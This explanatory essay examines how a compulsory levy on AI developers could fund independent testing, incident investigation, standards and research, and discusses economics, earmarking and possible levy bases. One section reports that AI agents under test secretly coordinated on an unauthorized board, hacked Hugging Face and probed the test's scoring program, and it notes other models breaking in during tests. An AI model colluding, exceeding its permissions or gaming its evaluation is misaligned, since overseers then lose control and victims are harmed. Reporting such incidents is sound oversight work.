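# Funding and governing shared AI safety infrastructure through a dedicated levy

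## What shared AI safety infrastructure is and who pays for it now

An AI safety levy is a proposed compulsory charge on companies that develop artificial intelligence. The proceeds could be spent only on safety work that serves the whole sector and the public. A public or semi-public body would collect the money and spend it on work such as independent tests of new models, accident investigations, technical standards and long-term research. New York State has gone some way towards such a levy, with an oversight office that is to recover its costs from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models.

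American politicians have proposed several other charges on AI companies. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) lists a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders for a one-time tax, paid in company stock, to start a public wealth fund, and a plan by Senator Mark Kelly for a fund to help workers, pay for infrastructure and limit environmental damage. Neither is mainly meant to fund safety work. Faivre and Cen argue that taxes on AI can put a price on harm, spread the gains more evenly and give public oversight a steady income; a safety levy serves the last of these aims.

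### What the infrastructure consists of

Shared AI safety infrastructure is the testing capacity, incident reporting, standards, research and expert staff that serve the whole AI sector and the public. It does not include a developer's own safety team, because that team works for one company.

- Independent testing establishes what a model can do, and how it fails, without relying on the developer's word. Governments use the results to judge threats, customers use them to choose products, and developers learn of faults that their own staff missed. Testers need methods, a track record and access to unreleased models, and each of these is hard to get without the others. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes the pool of people qualified to assess frontier models as thin. Inspection grew slowly in older industries too. Koivula and Tlaie (2025),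 in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, trace Germany's TÜV inspection bodies to a boiler explosion at a brewery in 1865, after which more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. Only over time did it grow into a system that covers vehicles and medical devices.
- Secure test facilities let outsiders probe a model without exposing its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model and that a thief could copy. Academic researchers also need computing power on a scale that few universities can buy. The US government opened a shared pool of computing and data, the National AI Research Resource, as a pilot in 2024. In June 2026 a House committee was still voting on the bill to give it a permanent basis in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).
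- Incident reporting gathers accounts of failures, and investigators then work out the causes. Every developer can learn from one company's accident, and so can the owners of systems that AI agents might attack. A reporting scheme needs a common format, legal protection for the people who file reports, and enough trust that companies will own up to embarrassing failures. The same House committee approved a bill telling the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, to start a voluntary programme for tracking AI flaws.
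- Standards set out how to run a test and how much evidence is enough. Regulators, insurers and developers all work from them. Drafting takes years because competitors and governments must agree on wording while the technology changes under them. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to put off its rules for high-risk AI systems from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and Christoph explains that the length of the delay hung partly on whether the standards were ready.
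- Long-term research looks for methods that nobody has yet, such as a dependable way to tell from a model's internal workings what it will do. Companies that do not exist today will use the results. Faivre and Cen call the present tools for auditing, measuring and evaluating AI nascent, although many of the rules that governments have proposed depend on them.
- Expert staff do all of this work. In its budget request for fiscal 2027 (the US government's year runs from October to September), NIST asked for 34 more AI posts, among them evaluation scientists and specialists in offensive hacking. The technical posts carry salaries of $143,913 or $169,279. NIST assumed that the 34 posts would yield only 25 full-time years of work in 2027, since a quarter of the time would go by with posts empty. In 2025 it had 81 AI posts and the equivalent of 67 people working in them. Faivre and Cen note that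 governments often struggle to compete with private companies for such people.

These parts depend on each other. A testing standard is of little use without testers, and an investigator with no experience of training runs will struggle to interpret the logs. Funding that stops after a year therefore achieves less than the amount suggests, because the staff leave and take their knowledge of the methods with them.

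### Public goods and the ways to pay for them

Economists call something a public good when one person's use leaves no less for others and it is hard to exclude people who don't pay. A street lamp is an example, since it lights the pavement for everyone who walks past. Free-riding means benefiting from a public good without helping to pay for it, like a household that drives on a shared lane all winter but never contributes to the cost of gritting it.

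Some kinds of safety infrastructure fit this definition better than others. A published standard fits well, because any number of companies can read it at once. A place in a secure laboratory fits badly, because other teams have to wait while one uses the machines, and the operator can refuse access. Test results fit only if the tester shares them widely. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) considers how far the idea applies across borders, using climate change, nuclear safety and global health as comparisons.

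The words for the money need keeping apart as well.

- A tax is a compulsory payment into the general public budget. The payer gets nothing particular in return. Sales tax on a pair of shoes is one.
- A levy is a compulsory charge on a defined group of payers whose proceeds the law reserves for a stated purpose. Some cities charge hotel guests a small sum per night and must spend it on services for visitors.
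- A fee pays for something that the payer receives or makes necessary, such as a passport. When a regulator divides its approved costs among the companies it oversees, each company pays a cost-recovery fee.
- A voluntary contribution is money that the giver may withhold, like coins in the box at a free museum.
- Earmarking, which British writers call hypothecation, means reserving the proceeds of a charge by law for one purpose. A law that lets a bridge operator spend its tolls only on the bridge earmarks them.

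Governments do not use these names consistently, so a charge's name matters less than whether the payer can refuse it and whether the government must spend the money on a specified purpose. Virginia, for example, has approved what Faivre and Cen believe to be the first American tax tied directly to the electricity that data centres use. Under the definitions above, it would count as a levy only if the law also fixed what the state must spend the proceeds on.

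### The Hugging Face investigation

An incident in July 2026 is an example of such work going well. Between 11 and 13 July, an attacker broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that the attacker was probably a swarm of its own AI agents, which it had been testing for hacking skill.

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do without human help, then investigated the agents' behavior. It published its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on 26 August, the same day as reports by OpenAI and by Redwood Research, another nonprofit. About 1,200 agents took part in the test, and each was supposed to work alone. METR found that they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board, and that about 700 of them joined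 the attack. According to METR, the agents seemed to be trying mainly to work out how the test's scoring program operated, and less to steal the answers.

Any company that runs many agents at once can use these findings. Its engineers can look for hidden channels between agents they believed were separate, and check whether their own scoring programs are vulnerable to the same sort of attack. The problem extended beyond OpenAI. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic had disclosed break-ins by its models at three organisations during badly configured tests. Hosting companies and regulators can also use the findings. Once the report was public, METR had no practical way to charge any of these readers.

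METR is funded mainly by donations. It has generally refused payment from developers for evaluating their models, though it has accepted free access and computing credits from them. METR's donors therefore paid for the August work, which benefited some of the richest companies in the world. The investigators also needed the messages between the agents, which were stored on a developer's systems. An outside body can read such records only if the developer chooses to share them or is legally required to.

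### Who pays now

In the United States, taxpayers pay for most of the public testing, through a small centre inside NIST. The centre began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by October 2026 was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). For fiscal 2026, Congress directed "no less than" $55 million to NIST's AI research and measurement work and "up to" $10 million of AI money to the centre, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) puts NIST's whole budget for the year at $1.85 billion, so the centre's share is at most about half of one percent.

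The administration has asked to raise the centre's funding from $11.0 million to $28.0 million in fiscal 2027, according to the slides in *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). NIST's written request gives the figure as $27 million. The two seem to differ because the slides measure the increase from the sum Congress enacted for AI, while the written request measures it from a base already adjusted for rising costs. The extra money would pay for rapid testing and published evaluations. NIST expects to publish eight reports on frontier models in 2027 and twelve a year from 2029 if it gets the increase, compared with four and then five if it doesn't. The same request would shrink NIST as a whole, cutting its quantum programme by 32 percent and its biotechnology programme by 35 percent.

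Congress has not yet set the 2027 figure. The Senate bill would give NIST $1.1 billion, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, which lists no separate amount for the centre. The House version would give NIST about $1.3 billion. In mid-November 2026 the government was running on a stopgap law that expires on 11 December, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026). A separate bill by Representative Jay Obernolte would authorise $20 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2032, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money. Obernolte called that amount "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, then withdrew it.

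Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, from November 2026, reports that the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. The government hired one director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report that three senior officials of the centre will move to the White House. The halt in publication matters most for shared infrastructure, because American taxpayers still pay for the tests but other developers, foreign governments and the public cannot learn from unpublished results.

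The Associated Press puts the American centre's $10 million at about one-eighth of the yearly budget of its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, which implies a British budget of roughly $80 million. In October 2026 the British government promised more funding in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the institute is to get an additional £120 million and a new AI Biosecurity Lab £100 million. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts the institute's extra money to $161 million.

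As part of the British package, OpenAI and Anthropic will also voluntarily supply up to £200 million in credits for using their models in the biosecurity work, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. That is up to twice what the government is putting into the lab itself. But each company's credits buy only its own product, at a price it sets, and the government cannot use them to pay biologists.

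The European Union has focused on staff with legal powers. Its AI Office, part of the European Commission, employs more than 140 people, including over 40 in the AI safety unit. The EU's general budget pays their salaries. Pisonero Hernández reports the staff numbers in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, citing a mid-2026 parliamentary reply by Commissioner Henna Virkkunen. Since August 2026 the office has been able to demand documents from developers, evaluate their models and fine them up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover. Christoph judges it significantly under-resourced for that mandate. He cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain, which recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. That is about four times the size of the current safety unit, if the two counts cover the same kind of post.

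Companies have one pooled fund. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 as an industry body for safety work, and that October the Forum announced an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million to pay for outside research. Part of the money came from philanthropists, including the David and Lucile Packard Foundation and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The Meridian Institute, an independent nonprofit, ran the fund at first, and the Forum later took over. The initial sum is about what the American centre now gets in a year, and no company has to contribute again. Koivula and Tlaie want the Forum to help start a larger fund, the AI Assessment Fund, tied to developers' capital spending.

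Philanthropy covers much of what remains. Koivula and Tlaie describe many independent assessors as relatively small, which leaves them vulnerable if they depend on fees from the companies whose models they test. Donations have helped them avoid that dependence, but Koivula and Tlaie judge this funding unpredictable and too small to support a whole profession. Both held fellowships at AI safety nonprofits when they wrote this, so they were describing their own part of the field. METR's case supports their point about unpredictability, because a donor could have ended that line of work at any time for reasons unrelated to its value.

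### Beside the industry's own spending

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a Tom's Hardware count published after their first-quarter results. The total has probably grown since. In July, Fortune reported that Amazon now planned about $220 billion, and SiliconANGLE reported that Alphabet had raised its plan to between $195 billion and $205 billion.

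| Safety funding | Sum | Time the four companies take to spend as much |
|---|---|---|
| US centre, fiscal 2026 | up to $10 million | 7 minutes |
| US centre, request for fiscal 2027 | $27–28 million | 20 minutes |
| All AI work at NIST, fiscal 2026 | at least $55 million | 40 minutes |
| UK AI Security Institute, yearly budget | about $80 million | 1 hour |
| UK AI Security Institute, extra money promised in October 2026 | $161 million | 2 hours |
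| AI Safety Fund, opening sum in 2023 | more than $10 million | 7 minutes |

For each dollar that Congress allows the American centre, the four companies plan to spend about $72,500. The comparison is rough because much of the capital spending goes on data centres that serve ordinary cloud customers, and the four companies do not include OpenAI and Anthropic, which train some of the most capable models. The table also leaves out the EU's AI Office, for which the best public measure is its headcount, and the private giving that sustains groups like METR. None of these gaps is nearly large enough to account for the difference.

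A ratio like that is relevant to what the industry could afford, but it does not measure how much testing or research would be enough. The people who write the budgets do not claim to know. When Obernolte withdrew his $100 million amendment, he told the committee that it was "not possible right now to know exactly how much money is required" for the centre to do its job.

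## Why developers underfund it and what a levy changes

Economic theory has a rule for the sum that Obernolte could not name, though the rule needs figures that nobody has for AI. The American economist Paul Samuelson published it in 1954. A community should keep adding to a public good until the benefits of one more unit, summed over everyone who gains, equal the cost of that unit. If MB₁ is the marginal benefit to the first beneficiary (what one more unit is worth to it), MB₂ the marginal benefit to the second, and MC the marginal cost, the condition is:

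MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

Everyone can use a public good at once, so its benefits to each user add up. A published test report is therefore worth producing if its total value to companies and the public exceeds its cost, even when none of them would buy it alone.

### Five developers and a dollar of testing

Suppose five developers could pay for a shared testing programme. Suppose also that each extra dollar of testing is worth $0.30 to each developer, because it reveals faults they would have missed, and $2 to the public, because it reduces accidents. The developers together gain $1.50, so the total return on the dollar is $3.50. Under Samuelson's rule, spending on a public good should increase as long as another dollar brings more than a dollar of total benefit, so the programme should grow.

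Yet a developer that contributes $1 gets back only $0.30. The other $3.20 in benefits goes to its four rivals and the public. The table shows the result for one developer deciding whether to contribute $1.

| Other developers that pay $1 | Its gain or loss if it pays $1 | Its gain if it pays nothing |
|---|---|---|
| None | –$0.70 | $0 |
| Two | –$0.10 | $0.60 |
| All four | $0.50 | $1.20 |

Each developer is $0.70 better off if it keeps its money, whatever the others do. So all five pay nothing and gain nothing, although each would have been $0.50 ahead if they had all paid. Blomquist and colleagues see the same problem in AI safety generally, because a company bears the full cost of safety measures but gets only part of the benefit.

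A levy of $1 on each of the five developers removes the option of not paying. The programme then has $5 to spend, each developer gets $1.50 of benefit for its $1, and the public gains $10. Developers might support such a levy if their rivals had to pay too. But if each developer gained only $0.15 per dollar spent, the five together would get back $0.75 per dollar and lose money. They would then have good reason to lobby against the levy, even though the total return, including the public's gain, would still be $2.75 per dollar.

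Developers do pay for some shared work, as the Frontier Model Forum's fund shows. One reason may be that a large company can gain more than a dollar from each dollar it spends on testing, in which case it will pay even if the others don't. The economist Mancur Olson called a group with such a member a "privileged group," and Blomquist and colleagues apply the term to powerful states that might fund safety work for their own sake. Such a funder still stops when spending another dollar would bring it only a dollar in benefit, however much everyone else would gain from more spending.

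### How much to buy, and what

The return would fall below $3.50 as the budget grew, because early tests catch the obvious faults and later ones find less. Suppose it falls by $0.25 for every $100 million in the yearly budget, and developers still receive the same share of it. Samuelson's rule then gives a budget of $1 billion, where one more dollar returns exactly one dollar. A developer acting alone would still spend nothing. If the five developers agreed on binding contributions, they would count only their own gains and stop at about $467 million. An industry-run fund could therefore end free-riding among developers and still be less than half the right size.

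A public body that ran the fund would not know these returns either, and asking the companies might not help. *The broken bridge of public finance*, an article in *Public Choice*, notes that people have reason to hide how much they want a public good if their tax depends on the answer. If a developer's charge rose with how much it valued testing, it would claim to value testing very little. If the charge were fixed, the developer could ask for whatever tests suited its own products without raising its bill.

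A levy brings in the same money whether or not the fund spends it well. A company can stop contributing to a voluntary fund if it thinks its money is being wasted, but it can't stop paying a levy, so someone else has to check the fund's choices.

Samuelson's rule also doesn't determine who should pay. In the example, developers receive 43 percent of the benefit, so if everyone paid in proportion to what they gained, taxpayers would cover the other 57 percent. Charging developers the full cost requires the further argument that an industry should pay for the oversight its activities make necessary. Faivre and Cen use this argument in their case for taxing the AI sector.

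### Three aims of a charge on AI

Each of the three aims that Faivre and Cen give for taxes on AI calls for a different way of setting the rate.

- Discouraging harm. The economist Arthur Pigou argued in 1920 that companies ignore costs that fall on other people, and that a tax equal to those costs would make them take notice. If a data centre's use of another unit of water costs its neighbours $5, the ideal tax on that unit is $5. The operator may then use less water, switch to recycled water or raise its prices, which reduces demand.
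- Redistributing gains. A government could tax unusually high AI profits and spend the money on workers who lose their jobs, or on residents whose electricity bills rise. The rate depends on how much it wants to transfer.
- Funding oversight capacity. The rate has to bring in enough to pay the testers, investigators and researchers. Faivre and Cen advise setting it no higher than the purpose requires, so that it distorts the market as little as possible.

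A safety levy chiefly funds oversight, so its revenue need not equal the harm AI causes. Suppose that each year a testing programme costs $100 million and AI causes $10 billion of harm, in proportion to the taxed activity. A charge meant to make developers pay for the harm would have to raise about a hundred times as much as one that funds the testing. It would also require an estimate of the harm, which Faivre and Cen call inherently speculative for the worst outcomes. A testing budget is much easier to estimate and audit.

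Raising revenue and slowing AI can also conflict. The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here* points out that a tax that sharply reduces AI use also shrinks its own revenue, while one that raises real money probably does little to slow AI. For a safety levy, leaving the taxed activity almost unchanged is an advantage because the income stays steady, but the charge itself will not make any developer more careful. Any gain in safety has to come from what the fund buys and from rules that make developers act on the results.

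### The case for and against earmarking

A World Bank paper from 1991 describes the aim of earmarking as protecting a kind of spending from "the vagaries of the political process".

Economists long disapproved of earmarking, or reserving tax revenue for a particular purpose. *Earmarked Taxation* (Bös, 1999) explains that the traditional theory assumed a single planner who decides all taxes and spending. Such a planner can already spend any amount on any purpose, so earmarking only removes options.

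In *The Economics of Earmarked Taxes*, the American economist James Buchanan (1963) used a different model of government, in which officials divide the budget between services and a voter then chooses only the total. Suppose a voter wants to spend $30 more on AI testing and nothing more on quantum research. If officials split each new dollar evenly between the two, she must approve $60 or settle for less testing. Separate taxes would let her choose the amount for each service. Buchanan later wrote that the traditional objection to earmarking assumed a political system with no democracy.

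Bös replies that voters never decide alone under earmarking. Somebody has to draft the proposals, and often one ministry collects the tax while another spends it. Each ministry also knows things that parliament doesn't, such as what the service costs. In Bös's model, this hidden information makes earmarking less likely to be the best choice. Politicians who want votes choose it more readily than those who want to maximise public welfare, and the result is inefficiently high costs. The finding is theoretical, but it clearly applies to AI, where a testing body will know far better than the legislature funding it what an evaluation costs.

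Finance ministries object to earmarked taxes mainly because they are rigid. The King's Fund's *Hypothecated funding for health and care* (2018) reports that the British Treasury has long opposed full earmarking, partly because each earmarked tax leaves less freedom to move money. The Treasury minister Patricia Hewitt told Parliament that the government generally set spending "according to need rather than the source of the revenue" (Hansard, 1998).

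The Social Market Foundation, a British think tank, gives an example of how earmarking can go wrong. It counts universities among the beneficiaries of earmarking, and their funding per student rose during the 2010s, while funding per student fell by 14 percent for further-education colleges and 9 percent for schools. Universities later came under pressure too, as their income fell behind inflation and fewer foreign students came.

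An earmarked charge can also raise too much. Bös describes a German state tax on water users whose proceeds went to farmers harmed by environmental restrictions. The tax brought in more than the farmers were owed, and the state dropped the earmark. A levy on AI spending could have the same problem because that spending grows so fast. The levy's income might double in a year when the supply of qualified testers hardly changed.

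The other main complaint is that earmarked money may replace existing funding. If a levy raised $30 million for the American centre and Congress then withdrew the $10 million it now allows, the centre would gain only $20 million. *The broken bridge of public finance* warns that earmarked taxes can fail in this way even when the government technically obeys the law. The Institute for Government, another British think tank, calls an earmarked tax "either undesirable or deceiving". If receipts determine the budget, spending depends on how much the tax raises rather than how much is needed. Otherwise, taxpayers can learn little from the earmark about where their money goes. The money could also be diverted outright, a risk that depends on who controls the fund.

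Still, the case for earmarking is stronger for safety testing than for a whole health service. The sums are small enough that reserving them hardly restricts the national budget, and the work suffers badly when staff leave. Earmarking would be much less rigid if the law reserved the money for safety work in general and let the fund move it between testing, research and investigations. The law could also require the legislature to keep up its existing contribution. An end date for the levy would force a review, which matters because taxes tend to remain after their purpose has gone. The United States introduced a "temporary" tax on telephone calls during the New Deal of the 1930s and repealed only part of it in 2006.

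### Other ways to pay

General taxation also prevents free-riding, since developers can't opt out of ordinary taxes. It suits a service that largely benefits the public, and it preserves the flexibility that finance ministries want. Britain funds its AI Security Institute this way, which shows that general taxation can support a serious institution when a government wants one. But the government may later withdraw its support, which is why Faivre and Cen worry about relying on appropriations alone.

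Voluntary pledges don't change the incentives in the example, because a developer that breaks its promise still saves $0.70 on the dollar. In 2023, according to Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives*, OpenAI announced that 20 percent of its compute budget would go to a new team working on severe risks from AI. OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year later, and both its leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. This is a single case, and it involved the company's own research, which the company could expect to benefit from more than it would from shared work. A promise to pay for something that also helps competitors would probably be even harder to keep.

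A government could instead order each developer to spend $1 on testing its own models. The five would spend the same $5, and no public body would handle the money. But none of it would fund a common testing method, and other companies would learn nothing from the results unless the law also required their publication. Faivre and Cen add that compliance rules often fall hardest on small companies, which can't afford specialist teams. They also argue that enforcement depends on public agencies and shared tools that no single company will fully fund. Mandates therefore work better alongside a levy than in place of one, since a regulator needs standards and skilled staff to judge whether a company has tested its models properly.

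Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive* proposes rewarding developers for safety research instead of charging them. The AI policy advocacy group wants Congress to create a tax credit worth 25 percent of a developer's qualifying investment in eight fields, including security against attack, alignment with human values, data privacy and bias. To claim the credit, a company would have to spend more than it did the year before, publish its findings (with sensitive parts removed) and maintain a public plan for managing risks. The Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service would run the scheme, which would expire after ten years.

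In the five-developer example, a 25 percent credit would not change a developer's decision. It lowers the cost of a dollar of research to $0.75, but the developer still gets back only $0.30. The developer would gain from paying only if the credit exceeded 70 percent. A 25 percent credit changes the decision only for projects that return between $0.75 and $1 to the developer per dollar spent, which tend to be those closest to its own products.

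The credit may also be smaller than it sounds. Haykel, who explains the proposal for the group, gives the example of a company with $1 billion of income and $40 million of qualifying research. Its $10 million "credit" exempts that amount of income from tax. At the federal corporate rate of 21 percent, this saves the company $2.1 million, or about 5 percent of what it spent on the research. An ordinary tax credit would save it the full $10 million.

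Either version would cost the government revenue and leave the research inside the companies. The publication rule would make some results available to everyone. But the proposal would not pay for an independent tester or a public investigator, so it could supplement a safety levy but could not replace one.

### Objections to a levy

Some critics say charging AI companies will slow innovation. The Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* warns that taxing computing power could reduce productivity gains and weaken American competitiveness. Faivre and Cen also take this risk seriously. Companies that stay may spend less on research, and others may move their work abroad. Korinek's *Future tax policy* (2026) argues that AI taxes should treat services sold to final users differently from investment in productive capital. Korinek is an unpaid member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory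 Council.

Nobody has measured how a safety levy affects innovation in AI, so the best available reply to the objection that it would slow innovation is that the levy would be small. A charge that covered the full $28 million requested for the American centre would equal about 0.004 percent of the $725 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest in 2026. Even the hypothetical $1 billion budget would equal about 0.14 percent. Charges this small are unlikely to affect whether one of these companies builds a data centre. They could matter to a small developer, which is a good reason to exempt companies below some threshold. The objection would also be stronger if politicians began using the levy to pay for other government spending.

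Companies may also see the levy as a licence to do harm. Faivre and Cen describe how a company may treat a tax as a price for carrying on as before, and they are most concerned where payment can't undo the damage, as with unsafe AI development. The risk is greatest when the charge rises with each harmful act, because the company can then compare the price with the profit. A safety levy based on a company's size doesn't allow that comparison, and the law can state that payment is no defence against a safety rule or a claim for damages. Discounts for good test scores would bring back some of the problem, and Faivre and Cen consider them fragile because a company can satisfy the test while changing little about the underlying risk. A legal clause also can't remove the political risk that a company will cite its payments when it lobbies against further regulation.

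A harder objection to answer is that a levy could displace developers' own safety spending. If developers pay $100 million into a fund and cut their own safety spending by $40 million, total spending rises by only $60 million. The lost work may also be hard to replace, because a company's own staff can examine a model throughout its training. Companies would be most tempted to cut tests that the shared body also runs. But the fund could also encourage in-house safety work, because published methods could make testing cheaper and independent testers might find faults that the company then has to fix.

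No AI safety levy has run long enough to show which effect is larger. If company spending fell after a levy, that alone would not prove that the levy caused it, since OpenAI disbanded its team without one. A weaker form of the condition that Americans for Responsible Innovation attached to its tax credit could help by requiring each developer to at least maintain its previous year's safety spending. Regulators would then need a firm definition of that spending, because a company could otherwise meet the requirement by moving ordinary product testing into its safety budget.

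## What the levy is charged on

The base of a levy is the quantity the government uses to calculate each company's bill, such as its sales or electricity use. The base determines who pays, how they can pay less, and whether the income holds steady as the technology changes. Ramzanali's *34 Ways to Tax AI* (2026), a catalogue from Vanderbilt University, lists ten charges on data centres, two on chips, three on data, ten on AI companies and their products, four on automation and five general tax reforms. His summary of what such taxes can achieve covers public revenue, the costs that data centres impose on their neighbours, layoffs, speculative investment and corporate power, but not safety testing.

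Profit, the usual base for taxing companies, would be a poor base for a safety levy. Ramzanali notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax. A levy on profits would raise nothing from all three. The levy could instead be charged on what a developer uses to build and run its models, on its sales, or on shares in the company.

### Chips, electricity and computing power

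A chip charge depends on the number or value of AI processors that a company buys or imports. Chip makers and customs offices already hold the records, and so few firms supply advanced chips that collection would be easy. Ramzanali names data-centre operators, importers and exporters as the payers. But an operator would pay once for a chip and then use it for years, so the income would rise and fall with the buying cycle while the testers' salaries stayed the same. The charge would not cover chips already installed, and a developer could avoid it by renting chips in another country. Chip makers could also design products that fall outside the legal definition of an AI chip. When the United States restricted exports of fast chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia slowed the connections on its A100 chip and sold the modified version there as the A800.

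Electricity is easier to measure continuously because utilities meter every large site. Representative Andrea Salinas has proposed a charge of one cent per kilowatt-hour on data centres with more than one megawatt of capacity. Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* reports that Salinas expects the charge to raise $1.76 billion a year, which implies 176 billion taxable kilowatt-hours. A site that drew just over one megawatt all year would owe about $88,000.

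However, a meter can't show what the computers were doing. Faivre and Cen ask whether electricity counts as AI-related if it powers a search engine whose results later help to train a model. Unless the law settles what counts, video services and banks would help pay for frontier testing. An operator could reduce its levy by using more efficient chips or, if the law counted only electricity sold by utilities, by generating its own. Faivre and Cen also expect companies to seek out places with low taxes. They suggest reserved grid capacity as another possible base. A levy on capacity would encourage operators to keep their demand predictable, but it is less clear how the charge would vary with a company's size.

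Capital spending is what a company pays for buildings, chips and other lasting equipment. Listed companies publish the total in audited accounts, and Koivula and Tlaie propose a fund that would collect 0.05 percent of it from developers. The published total includes spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's spending on delivery warehouses. A developer that rents its machines has little capital spending to charge, although cloud companies may pass the levy on to it through higher prices if the levy covers them too. A company that stopped building for a year would pay almost nothing that year, even if it kept training models on the machines it had.

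A charge on bought cloud computing would miss developers that own their data centres. Suppose two developers each use $1 billion of computing a year, and one rents it while the other owns its data centres. A 1 percent charge on cloud bills would cost the renter $10 million and the owner nothing. Google would gain because it runs its own data centres, while Anthropic, which rents much of its computing, would pay. To treat them alike, the law would have to assign a rental value to machines that developers own and use themselves.

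Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer performs to train a model. The developer keeps the logs, and a cloud provider may have usage records, but no public body has either, so a tax office would need the right to audit them. This base is the most closely aimed at frontier developers, but, as the Tax Policy Center points out, it shrinks as training becomes more efficient. A model that reached the same ability with a tenth of the computing would need just as much testing but bring in a tenth of the money. Developers could also reduce the levy they owe by training abroad, or by training a small model on the answers of a large one, which takes much less computing than training from scratch.

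A charge on training compute doesn't cover what a model does after training. The OpenAI test that led to the Hugging Face attack, for example, would not have increased the bill. PYMNTS, citing the Wall Street Journal, describes a broader proposal, a "compute tax" on the processing power used both to train and to run AI. That would cover internal tests, but it would also require the tax office to meter every data centre that runs models and separate AI work from ordinary computing.

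### Tokens, revenue and shares

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a surcharge on the use of models at the point of sale. The charge would apply where the model is used, so a company couldn't avoid it just by moving its servers. Developers bill many business customers by the token (a short piece of text, often part of a word, that a model reads or writes), so they already keep records of this use.

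A charge on token sales misses training and in-house use. Faivre and Cen report that Meta's Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion tokens, none of which Meta sold. Any company that keeps its most capable model for its own staff would owe nothing for it, although the Hugging Face attack shows that unreleased systems can do harm. Developers could also easily reduce a flat charge per token, because they decide how to divide up text and could switch to longer tokens.

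The AI Tax and Work Protection Act, a bill that Representative Greg Casar introduced in August 2026, avoids this last problem by taxing the value of tokens instead of their number. PolicyRisk's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* explains that a company would owe the larger of two amounts. If V is the market value of the tokens it processes, and R is its income from AI services and certain dealings with related companies, then:

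Tax = the larger of 2% × V and 3% × R

These rates apply when unemployment is 5 percent or lower, as *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) also reports. The token amount is larger only if V is more than one and a half times R. Suppose a developer sells $1 billion of AI services and processes tokens worth the same amount. It owes $30 million, based on revenue. If it processes another $1 billion worth of tokens for free users and its own staff, it owes $40 million, based on tokens. The formula therefore charges for some unpaid use, though at a much lower effective rate.

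The levy depends heavily on which tokens count. *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026) describes the first amount as the value of the tokens that companies sell, which would exclude in-house use. PolicyRisk's wording, tokens "processed", would include it, but the developer would then have to estimate a market price for a model it doesn't sell and would have an incentive to estimate low.

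Revenue from AI products is better documented than most of these bases, because accountants already audit sales. It also covers subscriptions that aren't priced by the token. The developer pays, but a laboratory that had raised billions and had no sales would owe nothing. A simple revenue charge can also tax the same work twice. If a small company pays a developer $60 to use its model and sells a finished service for $100, a 1 percent charge would take $0.60 from the developer and $1 from the small company, or $1.60 in all. A large company that owned both the model and the service would pay only $1. The law can remove this advantage by letting each seller deduct from its revenue what it paid to suppliers that had already paid the levy.

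Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed wealth fund uses shares as its base, and these are recorded in each company's register of owners. If a company issues new shares to the government, existing shareholders bear the cost because they then own a smaller portion of the company. Shares are a poor way to fund testing, since an unprofitable company seldom pays dividends and the testing body would have to sell some of its shares to pay its staff. A developer could also move its AI work into a partnership or a nonprofit that has no shares to give.

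### Thresholds and how companies stay below them

Most proposals exempt small companies, so the law has to define which companies are large. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses thresholds for computation and revenue. According to IRMI, a publisher of insurance and risk guidance, a frontier developer is one that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a large frontier developer is one that also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers share the costs of the state's oversight office, and those costs determine the total they pay.

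A common rule of thumb shows how close to the line a developer can stop:

Training operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Training a model with one trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on 15 trillion tokens takes about 0.9 × 10²⁶ operations, which is under the limit. Using 17 trillion tokens raises this to 1.02 × 10²⁶, which is over it. A developer near the limit could therefore avoid the levy by training on slightly less data.

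Revenue thresholds create the same temptation. Suppose a levy took 0.1 percent of all revenue from any company with revenue above $500 million. A company with exactly $500 million would pay nothing. If it sold another $1 million of services, it would owe $501,000, about half of the new income, so it might do better to delay those sales until January. If the levy applied only to revenue above $500 million, the company would owe $1,000 and have little reason to delay.

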